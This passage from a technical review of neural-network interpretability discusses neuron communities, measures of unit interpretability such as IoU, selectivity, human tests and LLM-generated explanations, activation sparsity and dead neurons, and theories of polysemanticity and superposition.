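"Sufficient" here means only that the community can stand in for the MLP neurons of those layers, since attention and all the other layers remain active throughout.

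Thousands of communities passed on some prompts. These are a few of the examples:

| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Top prediction | After removing the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a word that fits after "an" | 6 | "Diagnostic services play an" | essential (75%) | crucial (33%) |
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are (100%) | is (65%) |
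| Copy a name from earlier text | 7 | "should check the" | Delta (100%) | location (85%) |
| Add | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three (88%) | four (65%) |
| Hold back the word "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

The community for "an" consists of six of the 86,016 neurons in six layers. On 8,000 prompts that end in "an", removing these six caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only the six and four always-on neurons gave a median of 0.053. Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the four always-on ones caused a divergence of 3.15, less than removing the six alone. Perhaps the other neurons raise the probability of words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh this effect.

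Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with the other MLP neurons in those layers still off. The strongest neuron, in layer 14, reduces the average divergence from 4.56 to 0.68 by itself. Yet removing any single neuron from the full group, including this one, makes hardly any difference. Removing the strongest neuron and one particular partner raises the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third neuron raises it to 2.20. They call this redundant voting. An experimenter who ablated neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered, much as Bowers and his colleagues could remove some highly selective letter units without harm. Other communities are less redundant. In the one that copies names, removing one neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

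The function of the "an" community is unusually well defined, since 99.7% of the prompts on which the whole group passed the tests end in "an". But that figure applies only to the group, and a member might also matter on other prompts in combination with different neurons, much as each of the three "social security" neurons also responded to other phrases. The search is poorly suited to detecting this, because at each level of fineness it assigns every neuron to only one community. Evidence that a group has one clear function is therefore not evidence that any of its neurons has a single meaning.

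### How much of the model this covers

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when Shilov and colleagues required a single community to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% when they required twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons covered 6.7% of the prompts.

Some of this coverage would occur by chance. Shuffling neurons between communities, while keeping each community's size and layers the same, produced groups that still covered about 3% of prompts. The real communities covered 10.3%, which is clearly better but less impressive than the figure alone suggests. Even a covered prompt is only partly explained, because the community accounts for just some layers' contribution to the prediction.

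The functions are also mostly simple. A language model sorted the communities into types and put 42% under common phrases, such as "each other", and another 20% under suppressing particular tokens. Grammar made up only 3% of the communities but 15% of the classified prompts, because a few grammatical choices come up constantly. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, accounted for about 3% of the prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad. They suggest that dedicated neurons are most useful for frequent tasks with exact answers, but note that their method finds frequent tasks more easily.

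Neurons may still be the right units for the remaining 90% of prompts. The search looks only at the last token, so it misses neurons that process the two numbers of a sum earlier in the text, and it may have included too few examples of rarer functions. Shilov and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues (2026) that reports sparse computation by neurons in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with short descriptions that predict when those neurons fire strongly. They also credit Cammarata's thesis that networks are already clean as a motivation for studying neurons directly. But some computations may be spread over too many neurons for any method of this kind to isolate, and nobody has measured what share of the unexplained prompts depends on them.

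## How the interpretability of a unit is measured

People labelled most of the neurons described so far by looking at examples and recognising a pattern. To compare whole networks, or neurons with SAE directions, researchers need a score they can calculate the same way for thousands of units. They have proposed many such scores, but nearly all of them can be high for a unit with several unrelated meanings.

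### Overlap with labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored units against a fixed list of 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects. Their images came with labels for which pixels belong to which concept. In an image network, a unit is usually a detector that the network applies at every position, so its activations on one image form a coarse map. For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, enlarged the map to the size of the image and marked the region above the threshold. They then compared this region with the pixels labelled with a concept:

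IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", where the intersection and union are each counted over the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the unit is labeled only with the one that has the highest IoU. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

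The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept covers 1% of all pixels and the unit's region covers 0.5%, the unit passes if at least about 12% of its region lies on the concept. When people judged the automatic labels for units they could interpret in AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%.

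The method works better for comparing two versions of the same layer. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which preserves all the information, and the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. But the score doesn't measure how many meanings a unit has, because it keeps only the best label. It also gives low scores to units that respond to something missing from the list.

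### Selectivity for a class

Another family of measures uses the categories that the network learned to sort images into. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, took the class with the highest average activation and compared it with the rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. However, a unit that responds equally to two classes out of ten and not to the others scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to only five unrelated classes out of 1,000 scores 0.99. A curve detector would score low, because curves appear in images of many classes.

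Morcos and colleagues used the index to test whether selective units matter more to the network. They set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the error on test images grew. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the error less. This negative correlation came almost entirely from early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general.

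The disagreement that followed was partly about what counts as damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately and found that some units matter a lot for particular classes, more than randomly rotated directions. Removing such a unit can also raise accuracy on other classes, which hides the loss in overall accuracy. Even so, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports only a weak correlation (magnitude about 0.22) between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any one class.

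Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation only tests whether a trained network relies on its selective units, not whether it needed to learn them. To test the latter, they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. Their *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks do not need class selectivity and sometimes perform worse because of it. Training with the penalty suits their question better than ablation, but it doesn't tell us which units to study in a network that did learn selective ones.

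Different selectivity measures can also disagree about the same unit. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examined a unit in AlexNet whose 60 strongest images included 59 monarch butterflies. The unit scored 0.92 on an index like the one above. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images, and 72 other monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, over 99% of the images above the threshold were not monarchs.

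The last figure sounds worse than it is because monarchs made up only 1,241 of the 721,536 images. A unit that fired on every monarch and on 10% of the other images would be wrong 98% of the times it fired. Still, "monarch detector" is clearly a poor description of what the unit does over its whole range. Gale and colleagues think it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

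### Choosing between two images

If interpretability means that people can understand a unit, it can be measured by asking them to predict what activates the unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this test on 767 units in nine image networks. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then picked which of two new images activates it more. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

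Participants who saw photographs as the examples were right about 80% of the time, as we would expect if they knew the answer on 60% of trials and guessed on the rest. Synthetic pictures helped less. The newest networks did no better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and some did slightly worse.

These scores depend on using extreme images. In two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme new images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. The units that were easiest in the first version were not reliably easy in the repeated tests. So participants had learned something about what activates a unit most, but not much about its ordinary behaviour.

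A participant can also pass the test without finding a meaning common to all the examples. If a unit responds to cats and cars, and the nine examples include both, the participant only has to notice that one of the new images shows a car. Even if a unit has five unrelated and equally common meanings, nine random examples include the one that matches the new image 87% of the time. A participant who recognises every match and guesses when there is none would score about 93%.

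In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare neurons with dictionary directions. They learned the dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation instead of an SAE. This method approximates a layer's table of activations A by a product ZDᵀ, where Z and D have no negative entries. The columns of D are the dictionary directions, and Z gives the amount of each direction to use for each image. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest.

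They also found a flaw in the original test. If all the strongly activating images show monkeys and none of the others do, participants can succeed by picking the monkey without noticing what pattern the unit detects. In the second and third experiments, the researchers matched the categories of the two sets of examples as closely as they could. Altogether, 481 people took part.

| Experiment | Correct for neurons | Correct for dictionary directions |
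|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary directions scored higher than the neurons in every comparison, and their scores rose in deeper layers, while the neurons' scores showed no clear trend. ResNet50 also scored higher than VGG16 when participants judged dictionary directions, but not when they judged neurons. Studies that compare networks by their neurons alone, such as Zimmermann and colleagues', may therefore partly reflect how well each network's features line up with its neurons.

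This is good evidence that people find such directions easier to recognise, but the gap is modest. The comparison may also favour the dictionary a little, because each neuron was compared with one direction chosen from ten. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that matching the categories removed only some of the shortcut.

### Explanations written by language models

Testing people is too expensive for every unit in a large network. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced them with GPT-4. The method has three steps:

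- A language model reads passages along with one neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
- A model that sees only the explanation and new text predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
- The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones score about 0.

OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It acknowledged that the vast majority of them scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. A low score may therefore mean either that the neuron has no simple meaning or that the explainer missed it.

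Later researchers often replaced the second step with the easier question of whether the unit is active anywhere in a given passage. This is called detection scoring, and Heap and colleagues used a similar method, with marked tokens, on their random transformers. Detection scoring works badly if the passages are a random sample. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. In that case, any explanation that leads the judge to answer "inactive" every time will seem perfect.

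According to Zhang and Wang, the original method has a different weakness. It divides the range from zero to the unit's maximum activation into equal steps, so one extreme value can distort the scale. If the maximum is 100 and every other activation is below 10, a ten-step scale puts all the others in the lowest step.

### Why a perfect score can go with five meanings

A hypothetical unit has the value 1 on passages about any of five unrelated topics, such as chess, volcanoes, tax law, knitting and jazz, and 0 on everything else. Each topic makes up 2% of passages, and no passage is about two of them. A second unit, for comparison, responds only to chess but misses half of the passages about it.

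| Unit | Explanation | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|
| Five topics | "chess" | 0.43 |
| Five topics | "chess, volcanoes, tax law, knitting or jazz" | 1.00 |
| Chess only, half the time | "chess" | 0.70 |

The unit with five meanings gets a perfect score and the unit with one meaning does not, because the score measures how well an explanation predicts the unit's activations, and a list of all five meanings can predict them perfectly. A strict limit on the explanation's length would help, but it would also penalise single meanings that take many words to describe. It would not rule out vague phrases that cover several topics. A high explanation score is therefore evidence that the explanation describes the unit well, but little evidence that the unit has only one meaning.

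### When a good explanation is wrong

Scores also depend on where the examples come from. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, the source of the "interpretability illusions" mentioned earlier. The examples that most strongly activated a unit in BERT often suggested one clear meaning in one dataset and a different one in another. Suppose a unit's value is 10 on song titles and 8 on lists of battles. The strongest examples would all be songs in a collection of music reviews, but all battles in a history book with no songs in it. "Song titles" and "lists of battles" would each predict the unit well on one dataset, so a score from that dataset alone would not reveal the mistake.

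Huang and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. If an explanation says that a neuron detects a concept, the neuron should activate on *all* inputs that refer to the concept and *only* on those. They also tested whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. When they applied both tests to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons, even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the named concepts.

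Correlation can hide errors like these because strong activations affect it much more than weak ones. For example, a unit might have the value 10 on passages about chess, which make up 1% of all passages, the value 1 on an unrelated 10%, and 0 on the rest. The explanation "chess" then gets a correlation of 0.96, although ten out of every eleven passages that activate the unit are not about chess. Whether the weak activations matter depends on what later layers do with them, so this case also needs Huang and colleagues' causal test.

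Other checks have since given similar results. Heap and colleagues' work with random transformers showed that a unit can score well even if the network never learned it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt examined published SAEs for Llama 3.1 in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) and had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

### Do SAE features separate concepts better?

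Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared units on text that already had labels instead of using written explanations. They used Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, with five datasets whose labels include parts of speech, emotions and news topics. They compared SAE features with what they call neurons, which are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons.

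The first measure uses a list, for each concept, of the 80 units with the highest average activation. It is the share of all listed units that appear on every list. For four parts of speech, this was about 38% in Gemma and 18% in an SAE with about 16,000 features. Part of the drop may occur only because the 80 units are chosen from a much larger number in the SAE.

The second measure allows for units that respond to several concepts at different strengths. For each unit, let f₁ to f_k be the distributions of its activations on k concepts, and let M be their average. The separability score is

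D = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

where H is the entropy of a distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. If the unit behaves identically on every concept, D is 0. If the distributions don't overlap at all, D is 1. On news topics, the average was 0.37 for Gemma's coordinates, 0.65 for the smaller SAE and 0.71 for one with about 65,000 features. SAE features also scored higher on the other four datasets.

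These differences are large, but a unit can separate concepts without having only one meaning. For example, a unit with the value 1 on world news, 2 on sport, 3 on business and 4 on science gets a perfect score although it responds to all four. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic. They also give a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept, so a sparse feature that fires only once in the dataset would score 1.

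Their intervention tests, which tried to remove one concept from the model while preserving the others, provide some independent support. Suppressing activations in proportion to how typical they were of the concept worked better on SAE features than on the model's own coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting the relevant units to zero worked better on SAE features in only 19 of 40. So SAE features allowed more precise control, but mainly for methods that treat different activation levels differently.

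### The most active features

An average over a whole dictionary weights every feature equally, although a few features may account for much of the activation. Zhang and Wang therefore measure a feature's *dominance*, its share of the total activation on an input. If only three features are active, with values of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the SAEs they studied, which had 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input.

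Zhang and Wang's test, DAME, ranks features by average dominance and samples from each quarter of the ranking. A language model writes an explanation for each sampled feature. A judge then reads the explanation and orders three passages by activation, one each from the feature's low, middle and high activations. The score is the share of questions with exactly the right order, and guessing gives 17%. To check the test, they paired each of 80 artificial features with a correct explanation and one that swapped the middle and high activations. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. The method with equal steps did so for 67, and detection-style methods did so for at most 22.

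The evaluation covered more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 features. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest, and scored lower in about 65% of the SAEs. The difference was statistically significant in five of seven SAE designs. It persisted when the features compared fired equally often, when explanations could be longer, or when different models did the explaining and judging. The gap was largest in the BatchTopK design, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant quarter scored 69.9%. In the Gated design, dominant features scored slightly higher than the rest.

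The overall difference of 2.3 percentage points is small but fairly well established, though it's less clear how much it matters. Dominance measures a feature's share of the SAE's activation, not its effect on the output, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as contributing most to the model's computation. DAME also accepts an explanation that lists several topics, so the five-topic unit could do as well on DAME as on the older scores.

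Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates, which are features whose directions almost coincide. In one SAE for a small Pythia model, one feature fires on "the" and another mostly on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, but the cosine between their directions is 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations, the two directions raised the score of the same chosen word by similar amounts, and their effects on the output had a cosine of 0.94. Separate explanations of the two features could accurately describe when each one fires without showing that they have nearly the same effect on the output.

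## Sparse firing and dead neurons in transformer MLP layers

Many of these scores depend on how often a unit is active. In the MLP layers of many transformers, most neurons are inactive on any given token, which researchers call activation sparsity. The average fraction of neurons active per token doesn't show how activity is distributed among them. Suppose 30 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are active on each token, an average of 3%. Every neuron might be active on 3% of tokens, the same 30 might always be active while the other 970 never are, or 500 might each be active on 6% of tokens while the other 500 never are.

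A neuron that never fires is called dead and carries no information about the input. A neuron that always fires carries information only in how strongly it fires. So we need to know how often individual neurons fire, as well as how many fire at once.

### "Lazy" neurons in T5 and ViT

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured the share of MLP neurons that are active in T5, a language model, and ViT, an image classifier. T5-Base has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer and uses ReLU, so each neuron is either active or outputs exactly zero. Before training, about half the neurons were active on a token, because random weights give positive and negative sums equally often. After training, the average across layers was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer, with a range from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. ViT normally uses a smoother activation function,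 so they replaced it with ReLU to count zeros, and found 6.3% of neurons active.

A few frequently active neurons did not account for this. Over 409,600 tokens, 93.5% of the neurons in T5's first layer were active less than 10% of the time, and a few were active about half the time. None were dead, although the least active fired on only about four tokens.

Deeper and wider versions of T5 had a smaller percentage of active neurons. In a 32-layer version, many middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active. But wider layers had more active neurons in absolute terms, so inspecting every active neuron on a token would take more work in a wider model.

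### Dead, n-gram and positional neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found many dead neurons in OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Sparse firing doesn't require dead neurons, since T5 had none even on a much smaller sample, where rarely active neurons are more likely to look dead.

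"Dead" here means only that a neuron was silent on the sample. If tokens were independent, a neuron that stayed silent for 20 million of them could still fire on as many as one in 7 million. OPT's training text had about 180 billion tokens, so such a neuron could have fired up to around 27,000 times during training. Voita and colleagues accept that some of these neurons may respond to very rare patterns. Including dead neurons in the total also makes polysemantic neurons seem less common. If 70% of a layer is dead and 20% is polysemantic, two thirds of its live neurons are polysemantic.

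Many live neurons in the early layers respond to particular tokens or n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and each of those tokens activated it at least 95% of the time. The largest model had 5,351 of them, a small share of a network with more than 35,000 neurons per layer. Most detect variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The "school" neuron makes "district" more likely as the next word and "school" itself less likely. Over 80% of token detectors write to the residual stream in a direction pointing away from their own tokens, which suggests that they help remove the current word from the stream while the model prepares the next one.

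Other neurons depend on a token's position in the text and hardly at all on the text's content. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons each fire in certain ranges of positions, and together they cover every position. The largest models also have positional neurons, but none with this regular alternating pattern. The texts that activate a positional neuron can seem unrelated in subject, as with the arithmetic neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

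The 350-million-parameter model was an exception, with no dead neurons and much less selective firing. It is also the only one that applies LayerNorm after its attention and MLP layers. Voita and colleagues think this explains the difference, though a single model isn't enough evidence to confirm it.

### When inactive neurons are not exactly zero

All these counts rely on ReLU's exact zeros. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) describes the common activation functions as one family, f(x) = x × σ(βx). SiLU, described earlier, has β = 1, GELU is close to β = 1.7, and ReLU is the limit as β grows. For an input of −1, SiLU gives −0.27, GELU about −0.15 and ReLU 0.

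Most current language models use gated units, usually SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU layer computes two weighted sums for each neuron, u and g, and the neuron's value is u × SiLU(g). With u = 3 and g = −1, the value is −0.81. With u = −3 and g = 2, it is −5.28. A gated neuron can therefore take large positive or negative values, and its highest positive values may show only half of what it responds to.

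Because such neurons are almost never exactly zero, researchers have to choose a threshold. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, keep the largest values until they make up a fraction p of the total magnitude and set the rest to zero. If four neurons have the values 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, then p = 0.9 keeps two of them (50% sparsity) and p = 0.95 keeps three (25% sparsity). They choose the p that gives the highest sparsity while the model keeps 99% of its accuracy on a set of benchmarks. This measures how many small values the model can do without, which isn't quite the same as how many neurons are inactive.

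By this standard, the models could do without about half to three quarters of their neurons' values. The share tended to rise with model size, from 50% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 74% in the largest, but it fell from 71% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 66% in the 32-billion-parameter one. It also varied between tasks. Using a different measure, *Sparsing Law* (2024) found that sparsity hardly depends on model size.

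### Bringing back ReLU

Exact zeros save computation, so several groups have tried to restore them. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the activation functions of trained models with ReLU and then trained the models a little further. In Falcon 7B, the share of zeros rose from 1% to 94%, while average accuracy fell from 66.8% to 65.2%. The neurons' weighted sums barely changed during the extra training, so most of the new zeros came from sums that were already negative in the original model.

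Llama 7B reached only 62% zeros with the same treatment. *ProSparse* (2024) added a gradually increasing penalty on activity and reached 89% zeros in Llama 2 7B with comparable performance. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reached 80% zeros by simply switching to ReLU for fine-tuning, but the model was not competitive until the researchers also mixed activation functions during training.

### Sparsity inside experts

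Many current models are mixtures of experts. They divide an MLP layer into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the router picks eight of 256 experts with 512 neurons each, so about 97% of these neurons do not run on a given token. A neuron that is inactive for this reason might still have fired on that token if the router had picked its expert.

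Most neurons in the chosen experts also contribute little. Park, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, removed the smallest activation values in eight mixture-of-experts models until average benchmark scores fell to 95% of the original. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, reached that point after only 26.5% of values were removed. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) likewise reports that a small subset of highly active neurons retains most of a model's capability.

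These percentages are easy to misread because each study defines inactivity differently:

| Model | Neurons counted as inactive | Share |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base (ReLU) | Exactly zero | 97% |
| Llama 7B (SwiGLU) | Exactly zero | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (SwiGLU) | Removable while keeping 99% of accuracy | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B (gated) | Removable while keeping 99% of accuracy | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, within experts | Removable while keeping 95% of benchmark scores | 91% |

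Park and colleagues also looked at individual neurons in one expert from the first layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. After they removed the smallest 95% of values, 284 of the 512 neurons were never active, while a few were active more than 2,000 times. Neurons were active 235 times on average, which implies that the expert processed about 4,700 tokens and that the neurons active more than 2,000 times were active on over 40% of them. But 4,700 tokens, all from Wikipedia, are far too few to show that the 284 silent neurons are dead. Some may also have had small values that were removed.

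### Why training produces sparsity

Sparse firing doesn't require meaningful training data, although the data clearly affects how sparse a network becomes. Li and colleagues tested whether sparsity reflects the structure of the data, with each neuron specialising in something that occurs rarely. They trained ViT on images with random labels, and separately on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of neurons in each layer were active. When they used an endless supply of random images with random labels, which the network could not memorise, some middle layers were denser, with 10% to 20% of neurons active, but this was still far below the initial 50%.

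Li and colleagues suggest that the training process is the cause. Suppose a network's output is the sum of each active neuron's value aᵢ times its outgoing weights vᵢ, and the error is half the squared distance between the output and a target y. The error then changes with aᵢ at the rate vᵢ · (output − y). The neuron's own part of the output contributes aᵢ|vᵢ|² to this rate, which is positive. The other terms average to zero because the outgoing weights are random. An untrained neuron therefore adds noise to the output, and training initially reduces the error by making the neuron less active. The proof applies only to the last MLP layer at the first training step, since the weights soon stop being independent of the targets.

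Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, review other explanations, which rely on added noise, special training methods or very shallow networks. They propose a more general one based on flatness, which means that small changes to the weights barely affect the error. An inactive ReLU neuron helps with this, because slightly changing its incoming weights usually leaves it at zero. For a single input x, their main result is roughly

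number of active neurons = F / (|x|² × G)

F measures how sensitive the error is to the layer's incoming weights, so a lower F means a flatter error surface. G is the average squared gradient of the error with respect to each active neuron's value.

This equation holds for dense networks as well as sparse ones, so it cannot by itself explain why training produces sparsity. When Peng and colleagues trained ViT, F rose, but the denominator rose faster. The network became sparser without becoming flatter by this measure, which seems to count against the explanation. Stronger support comes from their attempts to lower the ratio deliberately, which increased sparsity by at least 36% compared with ordinary training.

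They also trained ViT with artificial activation functions that have a flat stretch where the output is not zero. In most of the deeper MLP layers, at least 70% of neurons ended up on the flat stretch, even though most activations were then non-zero. So training seems to push neurons towards the range where small changes in input don't change the output, which for ReLU is the range where the output is zero.

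### Rare firing and mixed meanings

Sparsity matters for superposition because interference does little harm when few features are present at once, as in the triangle example. But sparse firing is only indirect evidence of sparse features, since one neuron may help represent many features. Networks trained on random pixels and random labels also fire sparsely, so sparse firing doesn't show that a neuron represents anything meaningful.

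Sparse firing makes neurons easier to study. In T5-Base, a researcher explaining a layer's output on one token needs to consider about 83 neurons instead of 3,072. Exact zeros also make it clear when a neuron is active, which allowed Voita and colleagues to define token detectors strictly. The same definition would need an arbitrary threshold in a SwiGLU model.

A rarely active neuron can still have many meanings. If a neuron is active on 1% of tokens, and each phrase it responds to accounts for one token in 100,000, it could respond to 1,000 unrelated phrases. The "social security" neurons in Pythia are broadly like this.

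Frequent firing doesn't imply mixed meanings either. A positional neuron that fires throughout the second half of every text is active half the time and has one simple function. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes seven neurons in one layer of a language model that each fire on more than 75% of tokens, comparable to the "always on" neurons that Shilov and colleagues set aside. Yet they fire more than ten times as often on some kinds of token as on others. Studying what stops such neurons from firing may be more informative than studying what makes them fire.

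## Why neurons become polysemantic

Features that are rarely active together can share a neuron with little harm, but that doesn't by itself explain why they do. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Several rival explanations differ on whether more neurons, a different training run or just a better description would remove the mixing.

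### The argument from shortage

The superposition explanation rests on three premises:

- The network would make fewer errors if a layer represented more features than it has neurons. (A feature here is any property of the input that would help the network's predictions.)
- Few of those features are active on any one input.
- Later steps can tolerate the interference that remains.

If all three hold, a network that packs many features into shared neurons does better than one that gives a neuron to each of the most important features and drops the rest.

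Evidence that networks have fewer neurons than useful features is indirect, because nobody has a list of the useful features. Gurnee and colleagues pointed out that language models handle a large number of names and phrases, while a layer of the smallest Pythia model has only 2,048 neurons. But the model could handle many phrases by combining features of their words. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 directions for 512 neurons also suggests a shortage, but they chose its size, and Heap and colleagues found that even random networks yield dictionary entries that are easy to describe.

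The premise about rarity has better support. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text for Bricken and colleagues' model. If another feature were equally rare and independent of it, the two would occur together on fewer than two tokens in a million. Real features are not independent, but many pairs almost never occur together.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) gives an example of how a network can tolerate interference. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose a later neuron adds A and B, subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU. A car wheel sets both A and B to 1, so the result is 0.5. A cat ear sets only A to 1, so the result is 0. But a cat ear and a dog nose together also give 0.5, so tolerance depends on the features being rare. Later layers in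 Pythia could combine the three neurons for "social security" in this way.

If all three premises hold, packing would reduce the error, but training might not find such an arrangement. It might also make neurons polysemantic unnecessarily.

### Dividing up capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features should share. They define the capacity of feature i, whose vector in the layer is wᵢ, as

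Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 if the feature is orthogonal to all the others and smaller if it overlaps with them. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The total is 2, and in general it cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

The best allocation gives each extra unit of capacity to the feature that would reduce the error most. Suppose features A and B compete for one dimension. As A's capacity rises from zero to a full dimension, its gain, meaning the error reduction per extra unit, falls steadily from 10 to 6. If B's gain starts at 4, A should get the whole dimension. If B's gain starts at 8 and falls steadily to 4, A should get 0.75 and B 0.25, because both gains are then 7 and moving capacity between them would not reduce the error further.

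In their toy model, the most important features get a full dimension each, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. Sharing is more common when features are rare but strong. This refines the shortage argument by predicting both clean and mixed units in the same layer. It loosely fits the Pythia results, where whole languages seem to have dedicated neurons but individual phrases do not. However, even a feature with a capacity of 1, which doesn't overlap with any others, could have a direction that runs across several neurons.

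### Features that don't line up with neurons

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons for its features, as in the example of the cat and car directions at 45 degrees. If misaligned feature directions are the cause in a real layer, some rotation of its axes should give every feature its own coordinate. No rotation can do this under superposition, because there are more features than coordinates.

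*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much of the variation in the activations they capture. The most important components explained the network's function more completely than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Bau and colleagues found that a random rotation of an AlexNet layer removed 80% of its concept detectors. The two results are compatible if the neurons' axes are much better than arbitrary ones but not the best available. However, a few interpretable components don't show that a single rotation would separate all the layer's features.

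Directions of any kind may be the wrong unit for describing features if the network encodes them non-linearly. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(h) and ReLU(2h − 3) from a value h. For h = 1 the result is (1, 0), and for h = 3 it is (3, 3), which points in a different direction. Strengthening a signal can therefore change what it represents in later layers. For example, when Black and colleagues scaled up the activations of a layer in InceptionV1 for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

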